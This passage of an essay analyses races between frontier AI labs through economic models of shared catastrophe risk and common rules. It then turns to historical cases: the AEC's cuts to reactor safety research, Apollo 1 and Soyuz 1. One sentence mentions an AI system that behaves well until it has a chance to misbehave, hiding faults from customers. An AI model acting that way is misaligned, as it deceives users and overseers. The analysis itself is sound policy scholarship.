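Knowing a rival's position is dangerous when the rival is close. If the capabilities were 1.8 and 0.6 instead, learning them would make the leader safer, because it could stop hurrying and take every precaution. But in three out of four cases the gap between two teams is less than 1, and the leader then always gives up some safety.

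The finding about information depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck play a part and find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. When rivals learn each other's positions, they cut safety if the race is close and compete less if the gap is wide. If luck matters enough, the benefit of discovering wide gaps can outweigh the harm from discovering close races.

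### Three labs that share the danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each devote a fixed 5 per cent of their computing power to safety research and choose how to split the rest between serving customers and capability research, which makes AI more powerful. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

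If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value, and the three labs share the other half equally. A lab that arrives one year before its two rivals, which arrive together, has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three arrive at the same time.

The model asks how much safety a month's delay must buy before a lab will accept it. Gan measures this as a fall in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly hazard of catastrophe added up over the whole period. If one rule bound all three labs, they would accept a month's delay for a fall of 0.0025, enough to make up for receiving their profits later. A racing lab requires about 0.083, which has three parts:

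- 0.0025 for the later profits.
- 0.005 for the hazard externality. One lab's speed endangers all three, but the lab counts only the threat to itself, a third of the total.
- 0.075 for the contest, because a lab that waits alone gives its rivals a better chance of the prize.

A rule that applies to every lab removes the last two parts, because it is set with the danger to all labs in mind and delays them all equally. The table shows the results.

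| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Racing, with 25% for safety at every lab | 75% | about 16 months | 54% |
| One lab slows to 0.06% alone | 35% at its rivals | about 20 months for its rivals | 57% |

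Raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent helps, but the labs undo part of the gain. Each lab feels safer, so it moves computing power from customers to capability research until customers have none left. With the same safety share under a common rule, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 per cent. Audits like those in the White House accord of September 2026 have a similar weakness in the model because they don't limit speed.

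AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a way to keep labs from cutting safety work when they hurry. Its proposal would require labs to use at least 25 per cent of their computing power for safety and at least 70 per cent for customers, leaving no more than 5 per cent for capability research. Labs would also have to publish most of their safety work, so they would gain little by labelling capability research as safety research.

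A lab that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of what the common rule would. Its two rivals slow from 50 to 35 per cent because they have one fewer competitor for the prize. But they still finish in about 20 months, and a catastrophe at either would destroy the cautious lab too.

### Which assumptions drive Gan's result

The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies are assumptions that the AI Futures Project offered "for the sake of example". Gan then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose to spend half their computing power on capability research. The model can therefore show how much a common rule would slow labs that were racing this hard for the prize, but not whether real labs are racing this hard or whether the prize is the reason.

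The 69-month figure depends heavily on how much safety researchers learn while capability research is slow. Gan assumes that each year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. If researchers learned nothing, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Gan also assumes that researchers learn as much in an early month as in a late one. The AI Futures Project thinks late months are more valuable because researchers then have more capable AI to help them, and it warns that limiting research to a constant share adds most of the extra time early on. If so, the 69 months would improve safety less than Gan calculates.

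Capability research continues under the common rule, even though its share of computing power is only 0.06 per cent. The model assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so after 69 months that share is more than three times the amount a racing lab used for capability research at the beginning. Companies probably would not keep buying chips this fast under such a rule, since fear of falling behind is one of their reasons for buying them. Slower growth would change the takeoff period.

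The common rule reduces risk by less when the danger is smaller. If full speed carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the rule reduces it to 4 per cent, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no contest strength reproduces the assumed race, because labs would spend more than half their computing power on research even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, but not for a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous. Halving the strength of the contest lengthens the race to 29 months and reduces the risk to 49 per cent.

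Gan attributes most of the gap between racing and the common rule to the contest, but the contest's share depends on whether it is removed before or after the hazard externality. Removing it first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk, while removing it second closes only 39 per cent. The two effects multiply each other, since a lab that counts only a third of the danger is three times as willing to risk it for the prize. At the lower danger level, the contest accounts for 44 per cent of the gap on average, less than the externality.

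### Whether rivals can slow down together

In Gan's model, a voluntary promise to slow down would fail because each lab would gain by breaking it. But the labs choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't punish a lab that cheats by speeding up later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, where 1 is a firm's top speed. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

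A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate *β*. Let *λ* be the disaster rate that a race would bring, averaged in a way that allows for the danger growing over time. There are then three possibilities:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Even racing together pays better than staying safe together.
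- If *λ* is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, they may either race or keep to the speed of safety research, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, a permanent race can't last, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a disaster rate of 0.9, between the two cutoffs, both firms would be better off if they slowed together, but a firm slightly ahead that slows while its rival keeps racing does about 1.5 per cent worse than if it had raced too. This resembles the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Above the upper cutoff, the situation is closer to an analogy that Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers, used in *Time* in 2023. In her analogy, a crowd stands on thin ice with riches on the far shore, and anyone who sprints may drown everyone,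 including themselves.

Secrecy makes it harder for firms to slow down together. A firm that can hide its newest systems for a few months can build up a lead before its rival responds, so in the middle case the agreement can fail if the delay is too long. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information is dangerous, but in their model teams choose only once, so they can use what they learn only to compete. Firms that choose repeatedly can also use it to check that a rival is keeping its side of a bargain.

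Monitoring can still backfire if firms doubt that their rivals will ever stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can't restart once they stop. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster. When trust is moderate, they may stop at once or keep racing, and faster monitoring can make an early stop harder because each firm loses little by waiting for the other to go first. Once monitoring is fast enough, stopping becomes possible again.

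The number of firms also affects how much effort goes into safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them anyway, so they "may as well participate" (UChicago Harris, 2026). In the model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but when there are few firms it can also make the result safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety. Limits on chips could therefore do harm in an industry with very few firms.

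Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that one firm's credible commitment to go slowly can lead rivals to slow down too. Gan is less hopeful about such a promise. In Gan's model with three labs, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is more than three times the value each lab keeps no matter who wins, and by speeding up if it is less. In the main example, the prize is exactly three times that value, so rivals ignore a small slowdown.

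### When hurry costs little safety

A team with a large lead can take every precaution and still win. In the two-team example, this requires a lead of 1, half the range of capability. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find something similar for rival states. If the country behind is weak or only moderately hostile, it doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader keeps racing if safety research is also far behind, because it would lose too much by waiting for that research to catch up.

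Smaller prizes also reduce the temptation to cut corners. If the prize in Gan's model is a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, racing labs use 8 per cent of their computing power for capability research and the risk falls from 75 to 49 per cent. In the two-team example, halving enmity reduces the average risk from 33 to 19 per cent when teams know only their own capability, and from 42 to 23 per cent when they know both teams' capabilities. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that enmity may be low because coming first brings little advantage, or because a disaster would damage an economy that every firm depends on. But competitors act on the prize they expect, so the modest rewards of the atomic monopoly and the first jet airliner could have discouraged corner-cutting only if people had known beforehand how modest they would be.

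If every lab in Gan's model published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would raise the danger from its own systems as much as from its rivals'. This would remove both the contest and the hazard externality, so the labs would voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, which brings back part of the race. The model also excludes foreign rivals and people who would use published methods to do harm, so it is a weak argument for publishing everything.

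Some safety work makes the product better, but Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety always slows a team down. If safety slowed teams only half as much as in their model, five teams that knew neither their own capability nor their rivals' would choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the risk of disaster would fall from 60 to 20 per cent. If safety didn't slow them at all, they would all choose complete safety. The argument that safety work can improve the product applies best to faults that customers notice, such as a robotaxi that brakes for no reason. It applies much less to an AI system that behaves well until it has a chance to misbehave, because customers would see nothing wrong.

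A competitor has more reason to be careful when the danger falls mainly on itself. If the labs in Gan's model took into account all the danger their own research added, but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall from 75 to 33 per cent. And if a disaster ruined only the firm that caused it, firms would have no reason to join a race that they expected would leave them worse off if they won.

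All these models treat a lab as one decision-maker that knows its own risks. They can represent managers who move money or shorten the time for safety work, but not managers who overrule an engineer or engineers who keep a fault to themselves. The manager who sets deadlines also may not share the company's risk. As a result, a company can take more risk than its owners would choose, even when the owners would bear the whole loss.

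## Reactor safety research and the push for the breeder

The best-documented case of money moving away from safety research comes from American nuclear power. In the late 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the government agency that both promoted and regulated the industry, cut its research on the safety of the reactors that companies were then building, while pushing to develop a different type, the breeder. In *Containing the Atom*, J. Samuel Walker (1992) reconstructs these decisions from the agency's own records. He wrote the book as a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inherited the AEC's regulatory work, but he openly criticizes the AEC.

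### How a reactor core can melt

Most power reactors that American companies have built are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. Uranium atoms split inside the fuel and heat the water, turning it to steam that drives a turbine. The fuel sits in thin tubes, usually made of zirconium, and bundles of these tubes make up the core.

If a large pipe breaks, the water gushes out. Engineers call this a loss-of-coolant accident. The chain reaction stops, because it needs the water to slow down the neutrons that split the atoms. But the radioactive products of earlier splitting keep giving off heat, at first about 7 per cent of what the reactor makes at full power. A plant that supplies 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, so about 200 megawatts remain at first. Without cooling, this can melt the core. The hot zirconium tubes also react with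 steam, which makes them brittle and releases hydrogen and more heat. If the tubes shatter and the core collapses, water may no longer be able to flow through it.

An emergency core cooling system sprays or floods the core with fresh water after a break in the reactor's normal cooling system. In small reactors it was a backup, because engineers expected the containment building to hold in any radioactive material. By 1966 the AEC's experts had realised that the molten core of a large reactor might break through the containment. From then on, people living near a plant depended mainly on the emergency cooling, which nobody had tested in a real reactor accident.

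### The rush to order reactors

The number of such plants was about to grow quickly. In 1963 General Electric, which was competing with Westinghouse to sell reactors, offered to build a complete 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million. It expected to lose money on the plant but hoped to create a market. Westinghouse responded with similar offers, and the two companies sold about a dozen plants this way before General Electric ended its fixed-price contracts in June 1966. Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, offer an educated guess that the two companies lost about $1 billion in total.

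The low prices helped convince electricity companies that nuclear power was a good investment. They ordered 7 reactors in 1965, 21 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Many of the new plants were to produce 800 to 1,100 megawatts, but the industry had only run plants of about 200 megawatts. Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *Innovation Pathway Study*, calculate that companies had ordered 70,000 megawatts of capacity before the first full-scale commercial plants began operating. The buyers therefore had almost no evidence of what a large reactor would cost or how well it would work.

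Montgomery and Quirk's figures show how far the first cost estimates fell short of the final costs of plants finished by the start of 1977.

| Year of order | First estimate, per kilowatt | Final cost, per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | $120 | $240 |
| 1966 | $125 | $240 |
| 1967 | $150 | $365 |
| 1968 | $155 | $460 |

Inflation accounts for part of the difference, since general prices rose by 69 per cent between 1967 and 1976. But some of the plants ordered in these years were still unfinished and were likely to cost even more. Montgomery and Quirk attribute most of the early overruns to factories, builders and regulators being unable to keep up with the orders. For overruns after 1970, they put more weight on new safety and environmental requirements, many of which opponents won through the licensing process.

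Komanoff (1985), in *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject*, calculates that reactors finished in the mid-1980s cost about six times as much as those of the early 1970s, after inflation. Komanoff, a critic of the industry, faults the government's forecasting method. Its estimators added up the labour and materials for a design and allowed another 10 to 15 per cent for surprises. But safety requirements kept changing the design during construction, and costs rose by about 14 per cent a year on top of inflation. Each year's increase was about as large as the allowance for the whole project.

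Some of the capacity forecasts also went wrong. In 1962 the AEC expected the country to have about 40,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980. In 1967, at the height of the boom, it raised this to between 80,000 and 110,000. Actual capacity in 1980 was about 52,000 megawatts, much closer to the forecast made before the boom. The AEC also expected nuclear plants to supply half of the country's electricity by 2000, but they supplied about a fifth. By 1975 companies were cancelling more reactors than they ordered.

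### Why the breeder came first

Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that light-water reactors mainly use. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. In a breeder, a blanket of uranium-238 surrounds the core and absorbs spare neutrons, which turn some of it into plutonium, which can also fuel a reactor. A breeder can make more fuel this way than it uses. Breeding plutonium works best with fast neutrons, and water slows neutrons, so the AEC chose liquid sodium as the coolant. Sodium reacts violently with water, which makes it hard to handle.

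The AEC made its case for the breeder in a 1962 report to President Kennedy. According to *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986), the AEC predicted that the country would exhaust its cheap fossil fuels within 100 years and all of them within 150 to 200. It argued that there was too little uranium-235 to replace them for long, so only breeders could provide for future generations. A shortage a century away was a reason for long-term research but did not obviously require haste. Philip Sporn, a former head of one of the largest power companies, thought the report made the breeder sound too urgent, and Kennedy did not endorse the report.

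The pressure for speed came largely from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress and generally got its way there. In November 1964 the AEC put Milton Shaw in charge of reactor development. Shaw came from Admiral Hyman Rickover's naval reactor programme, which was known for tight central control. A year later, at Shaw's urging, the AEC made the sodium-cooled breeder its highest priority in reactor development. In June 1971 President Nixon called the breeder "our best hope today" for clean and economical energy, and set a target of demonstrating one by 1980. He also had a political motive, as he was planning to reorganise the government and wanted the support of Chet Holifield, a leading Joint Committee member who was keen on breeders.

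The AEC pursued the breeder mainly because it expected a fuel shortage, rather than to beat other countries. Walker explains the agency's priorities chiefly by the need for fuel, as do Holl and colleagues. American policy had also long aimed to keep the country competitive in nuclear technology, and Britain, France and the Soviet Union were all developing breeders. The French and Soviet prototypes were producing power by the end of 1973. The breeder was a top priority within the AEC, but it never took a share of national income like that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

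The expected uranium shortage did not happen, because prospectors found more uranium and the growth in demand for electricity fell from about 7 per cent a year before the 1973 oil embargo to about 3 per cent after 1975. With uranium cheap, the United States lost very little by being behind in breeders. Congress ended funding for the planned demonstration breeder at Clinch River, Tennessee, in 1983. France built a full-size breeder, Superphénix, but closed it in the 1990s after about a decade of intermittent operation.

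### Where the safety money went

In the mid-1960s the AEC spent more than $30 million a year on safety research for light-water reactors. From 1968 to 1971 it spent about $23 million a year. After inflation, funding had fallen by more than a third by 1971. Between 1965 and 1968, companies had ordered 75 reactors, nearly all of them light-water. Safety research for breeders received $5.2 million in fiscal year 1969 and $7 million in 1970.

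General austerity is part of the explanation. The Vietnam War and President Johnson's social programmes were expensive, and the Bureau of the Budget was looking for savings. It asked why spending on safety research should grow when the AEC was licensing reactors it had judged safe. The AEC answered that most of these plants so far had only construction permits, and that many safety questions remained before it could let them operate.

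Austerity only partly explains the fall. According to Walker, the Bureau of the Budget refused the large increases the AEC wanted but did not insist on cutting safety research. Shaw had to divide a limited budget and chose to reduce light-water research and increase breeder research. The published figures fit this account. In 1970 the two kinds of safety research together received about $30 million, close to what light-water research alone had received a few years earlier. Unless breeder safety already had a large budget in the mid-1960s, most of the nominal fall in light-water spending was money moved to breeder safety research.

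The transfer moved money from light-water reactor safety research to breeder safety research. Breeders needed that research, as the Enrico Fermi breeder near Detroit had partly melted in 1966. But the AEC was paying to make a future reactor safe while it still had basic questions about the reactors that companies were building near cities. Work on breeder safety also brought the breeder closer, whereas more work on light-water reactors could only delay their licences or confirm what their makers already believed.

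Shaw's choice was in line with his superiors' wishes. The AEC's commissioners and the Joint Committee both wanted quick progress on the breeder. Walker thinks that even strong protests from the agency's regulatory staff would have been futile.

### Why the main safety experiment was late

The AEC's most important safety experiment was the Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT, at its reactor testing station in Idaho. Researchers would build a small reactor that produced 50 megawatts of heat, then drain its cooling water to see whether the emergency system could protect the core. In 1967 they planned to start the tests with nuclear fuel in May 1971, but by early 1970 they expected to start in late 1974. They ran the first one in December 1978.

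Much of this delay had little to do with the breeder. Shaw said that the contractor, Phillips Petroleum, managed the project badly and failed to hire enough good engineers. Phillips denied that there were serious problems, but another company soon took over the main responsibility. The AEC had also changed the experiment in 1967, from studying what happened if nothing stopped the accident to testing emergency cooling. The change made the results much more useful, but construction almost stopped for two years while engineers redesigned the equipment.

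Shaw's strict quality rules slowed the work further. He wanted the test reactor to meet high engineering standards so that a faulty weld or valve would not spoil the results. Phillips objected that this would require extensive redesign and cause long delays, even though the reactor was going to be deliberately put through an accident. Both had a point, since researchers would learn nothing about emergency cooling from a test that failed because of a bad valve, and good results would be of little help if they came years after the reactors had started running.

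LOFT's budget rose gradually during these years, though inflation and the quality rules used up much of the increase. LOFT would probably have been late even if nobody had wanted a breeder. The lack of money did more obvious harm to smaller experiments, some of which the AEC suspended or ended. These losses also affected LOFT, because its designers relied on small tests to work out what to expect.

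The manufacturers could have paid for more research themselves, as the AEC and Congress urged, but they thought their designs were already safe. Theodore Rockwell, who chaired an industry task force on the subject, complained that researchers were studying accidents that were very unlikely to happen. The companies' position, as a staff member of the AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards summed it up after a meeting, was that the AEC had raised the questions and so should pay for the answers. The committee itself wanted a larger and faster research programme. It pointed out that nobody had measured the new plants' safety margins or shown that they had any.

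The manufacturers may have been sincere, but they also stood to lose from bad results. Their refusal left the AEC as almost the only funder of research that might show a need for expensive changes, so Shaw's choices mattered a great deal.

### The cooling tests of 1970

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests to prepare for LOFT. They used a model core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor, and heated it with electricity instead of nuclear fuel. They let the cooling water escape through a break in a pipe and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel kept the emergency water away from the core, about 90 per cent of that water flowed out through the same break, and the contractor reported "little or no cooling".

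The result did not show that emergency cooling would fail in a real plant. The model was tiny and had only one loop of pipes to carry water to the core and back. Commercial reactors had two to four, so if one loop broke, water might still reach the core through another. Other tests of emergency cooling had gone as expected. But the researchers were worried because their calculations had not predicted this failure, and the AEC was relying on similar calculations to judge whether full-size plants were safe.

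Manufacturers believed that fuel tubes would hold together as long as they stayed below 2,700°F. In tests at the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, the tubes became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or 35 minutes at 1,950°F. The researchers also found that hot tubes could swell much more than industry tests had indicated, possibly blocking the flow of water between them.

Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, asked a group of senior staff under the nuclear engineer Stephen Hanauer to investigate. Hanauer learned that eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT in Idaho would lose their jobs within months unless the AEC found more money. Technicians had already taken apart the model used in the 1970 tests to build a better one, but had no money to reassemble it. Hanauer asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?"

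The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the Joint Committee, until two committee members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. The *Washington Post* published the story on 26 May 1971. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, then asked the budget office to restore funds for research "on a crash basis". The office offered $2 million, but one of the AEC's senior managers thought the agency needed another $30 million to $40 million.

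### The hearings and the end of the AEC

On 19 June 1971, before Hanauer's group had finished, the AEC issued temporary rules for emergency cooling. Owners had to show that fuel tubes would stay below 2,300°F in an accident. They also had to assume that emergency water injected during the first rush of escaping steam and water would be lost. Some plants would have to run at 2 to 8 per cent below full power. The AEC thought the rules gave an adequate margin, but it also had political reasons to hurry. More than fifty plants were waiting for licences, several regions were short of electricity, and the Joint Committee was about to hold hearings on why licensing took so long.

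In July the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded two years earlier to oppose the misuse of technology, argued that emergency cooling was likely to fail and called for a halt to new operating licences. Some scientists at Oak Ridge also privately doubted that the rules' 2,300°F limit was low enough. In December the licensing board for the Indian Point 2 plant, near New York City, declined to approve a licence without better information.

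In January 1972 the AEC opened public hearings on emergency cooling, which continued on and off until July 1973. Opponents questioned the agency's own experts, whose disagreements with one another became public. At the end of 1973 the AEC adopted stricter permanent rules, including a limit of 2,200°F. By then its new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, had taken safety research away from Shaw's division, and Shaw had resigned.

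Congress abolished the AEC in October 1974, giving reactor development to a new energy agency and regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, Rofer (2015) describes the cut in safety research as the final straw. The dispute strengthened the argument that one agency should not both promote and regulate nuclear power, but Congress might well have broken up the AEC without the failed tests. Critics had been making that argument since about 1960, Nixon had proposed merging the government's energy programmes in 1971, and the oil embargo of 1973 made the merger much more urgent.

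### What the later tests showed, and Three Mile Island

When researchers finally drained LOFT's nuclear core in December 1978, the emergency water reached the fuel and cooled it. The fuel tubes stayed far below the legal temperature limit and cooler than in the licensing calculations. Later tests of large pipe breaks also went well. LOFT was only about a sixtieth as powerful as a large commercial reactor, so the tests could not prove that every plant was safe, but they suggested that the AEC's calculations had been cautious. Walker concludes that the problems with emergency cooling were solvable, given time, money and effort.

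The manufacturers were therefore largely right about large pipe breaks, but they didn't have the evidence to be so confident in 1970. The public went without that evidence for years while dozens of large reactors started up. The delay also led people to trust the AEC less, and electricity companies had to make late changes and run reactors at reduced power.

On 28 March 1979, less than four months after the first nuclear LOFT test, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water. About half of the core melted, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes no major release of dangerous radiation. Rofer, who worked in a reactor division at Los Alamos that closed during Shaw's reorganisation, argues that continued research might have led to changes in time to prevent the accident.

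The main research programme, however, concentrated on the sudden rupture of the largest pipe, while at Three Mile Island a valve stuck open and let water out slowly. The emergency cooling started automatically, but misleading instruments made the operators think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Better evidence that the system could cool a core after a large break would not have shown them that they needed to leave it running. The research had not ended either, since LOFT continued under the new agencies.

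A more plausible version of Rofer's argument is that the delay kept researchers from studying small leaks sooner. They turned to small leaks at LOFT after the accident, and might have done so years earlier if they had finished with large breaks in 1972, as planned. But the industry already had a warning from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open there, and the operators, as at Three Mile Island, had cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power and the core survived. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to tell operators at its other plants not to make the same mistake, but the advice had not reached Three Mile Island when the valve stuck there.

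## Deadlines that cut testing and deadlines that did not

Three American astronauts died in January 1967 and a Soviet cosmonaut died that April, while both countries were rushing their space programmes. The Americans then stopped crewed flights for 20 months, rebuilt their spacecraft and still landed on the Moon within the decade, as Kennedy had promised. So a deadline can harm testing much more in one year than in the next, even in the same organisation.

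### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch at Cape Kennedy, Florida, in a spacecraft on top of an unfuelled rocket. The cabin held pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch (psi), slightly above the pressure of the air outside. In orbit it would have held oxygen at 5 psi. Air is about a fifth oxygen, so the cabin contained more than five times as much oxygen as the same volume of outside air, and many materials burn violently in those conditions.

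At 6.31 that evening a fire started, probably from an electrical spark. The cabin burst about 15 seconds after the crew reported the fire, according to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), and the fire ran out of oxygen about ten seconds later. The hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut. Even in normal conditions the crew needed at least 90 seconds to open it. Technicians took nearly five minutes to get in, and by then all three men had died from breathing toxic gases.

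NASA had not classed the test as hazardous because the rocket was empty. American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* explains that NASA reserved that label for tests with dangers such as fuel, explosives or high-pressure tanks. No fire or medical teams stood by, and nobody had written a procedure for getting a crew out of a burning cabin.

Some people had warned of the danger. In 1964 Frank Hendel, a scientist at North American Aviation, which was building the spacecraft, wrote in a journal that the fire hazard from pure oxygen was "especially great on the launching pad". Oxygen fires broke out at several American test sites between 1964 and 1966. Four months before the accident, Hilliard Paige of General Electric warned Joseph Shea, who managed the spacecraft programme, about the risk of fire on the ground, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*.

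The best-known warning, the *Phillips Report* (1965), was more about quality, cost and delay than about fire. General Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo programme, reviewed North American in late 1965 because its work was late and over budget. The report criticised the company for poor workmanship, for shipping hardware that still needed thousands of hours of work, and for an "alarming trend of crisis operation" in which current problems crowded out future tasks. Phillips feared that "delayed and compromised" test programmes would leave NASA without properly tested spacecraft for the Moon landing.

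NASA officials told the Senate that the problems Phillips found had nothing to do with the accident. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy were less sure. They pointed out that the spacecraft had been on the production line during Phillips's review, and that nobody had found the exact source of the spark.

### What the investigators blamed

NASA's official investigators, the Apollo 204 Review Board, published eleven findings in April 1967 in *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*. The Board did not name the schedule as a cause in any of them. It blamed the failure to recognise the test as hazardous, the amount of flammable material in the cabin, the lack of any means of escape, and faults in design and workmanship. In its summary report, the Board concluded that the Apollo team had been so absorbed in the difficult problems of space travel that it neglected "certain mundane but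 equally vital questions of crew safety".

Still, some of the findings look like signs of haste. North American delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering orders unfinished, and engineers issued 623 more after delivery. At 5.30 the evening before the test, staff received 209 pages of revised instructions. The Board concluded that the revision had not contributed to the accident, but its late arrival had kept people from learning the procedure. Frank Borman, the astronaut on the Board, told a House subcommittee in *Investigation Into Apollo 204 Accident* that he would want such instructions two days ahead.

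In the hearings published as the U.S. Senate's *Apollo Accident*, Borman testified that he had never seen NASA knowingly sacrifice crew safety to an operational requirement, and that he would have entered the spacecraft that morning without hesitation. His testimony is good evidence that people at NASA did not think they were taking a reckless risk. It is weaker evidence that the schedule did no harm, because a deadline can also leave people too little time to notice a danger.

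The Board was not well placed to judge the schedule. Six of its eight members worked for NASA, and members of Congress complained that it had not asked whether weak management had allowed the danger to build up. Some outsiders quickly blamed the deadline. The *New York Times* called the timetable meaningless and highly dangerous, and Senator William Fulbright called the goal of landing by 1970 the "root cause of the tragedy".

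The best evidence that the schedule mattered came from James Webb, the head of NASA. In November 1967 he told the Senate committee that some changes in the redesigned spacecraft used knowledge that NASA already had at the time of the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". He said other changes used knowledge gained after the fire. He gave the removal of flammable material as an example of a change but did not say which kind it was.

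NASA had also put off a better hatch. It had originally rejected a quick-opening design because the hatch might open accidentally in space. By the time of the fire, NASA was preparing an outward-opening hatch for the next version of the spacecraft, and Borman testified that this would have saved the crew. But the astronauts had asked for it mainly so they could get out more easily for spacewalks and at the end of a flight. If NASA had waited for the new version before putting anyone aboard, the crew would probably have lived, even if nobody had understood the danger of fire.

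More time alone might not have revealed that danger. NASA had used pure oxygen throughout its Mercury and Gemini programmes, and its deputy head, Robert Seamans, admitted in Time's *Locking the Fire Doors* that six years of successful flights had made it less alert. As with metal fatigue in the Comet's cabin, engineers had not run the test that could have revealed the problem. They had tested the cabin materials in oxygen at 5 psi, but not at the pressure they used on the launch pad. The schedule probably made the accident more likely by keeping the old hatch and some known hazards in place, but the main mistake was overconfidence, which can develop without a deadline.

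### Soyuz 1

Soviet engineers had much plainer warnings than their American counterparts. The Space Review's *Fifty years later* describes their three attempts to launch the new Soyuz spacecraft without a crew. In November 1966 the first ship pointed the wrong way for its return to Earth and was lost. In December an aborted launch ended in an explosion that wrecked the pad. In February 1967 searchers recovered the third ship from the bottom of a lake, with a hole in its heat shield.

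Another uncrewed test was the obvious next step. But no cosmonaut had flown for two years, during which NASA had flown ten crewed Gemini missions. Vasily Mishin, the head of the design bureau, asked everyone responsible for a part of Soyuz whether it was ready for a crew, and most said it was. Ivan Prudnikov, a department chief, objected that the improved heat shield needed more testing. On 25 March General Nikolai Kamanin, who ran cosmonaut training, told the officials overseeing the project that some cosmonauts had had doubts, but that Mishin had repeatedly said the ship was reliable and "we believe Mishin."

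Vladimir Komarov took off on 23 April. He was supposed to meet a second ship carrying three cosmonauts, but his own ship had serious faults, and controllers called off the second launch. The next day his parachute system failed and he died on impact. Prudnikov had objected to the heat shield, not the parachute. A fourth uncrewed flight would have tested the parachute again, though it might not have exposed the fault.

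The programme was under political pressure to fly. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and Dmitry Ustinov, who oversaw the space programme for the Communist Party, both wanted a flight, probably close to the May Day holiday. In a 1990 interview, Mishin complained of ignorant officials shouting "Let's go, let's go!" at exhausted engineers. He also insisted that the pressure had not caused any mistakes, because no supervisor would have approved the flight without being certain of his own system. Mishin had approved it too, so he had a reason to say this. The Space Review partly blames political pressure and partly blames managers who discouraged dissent. These causes are hard to separate, since people are less likely to raise doubts when they know what answer their leaders want.

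Some of the most popular stories about the flight lack good evidence. In one, Komarov died screaming with rage at the engineers while American listening stations recorded him. In another, the Soviet premier wept while speaking to Komarov by video. The recordings of Komarov's conversations with the ground contain neither scene, and he is calm and professional in them. They are incomplete, but they include all the crucial exchanges with the people directing the flight.

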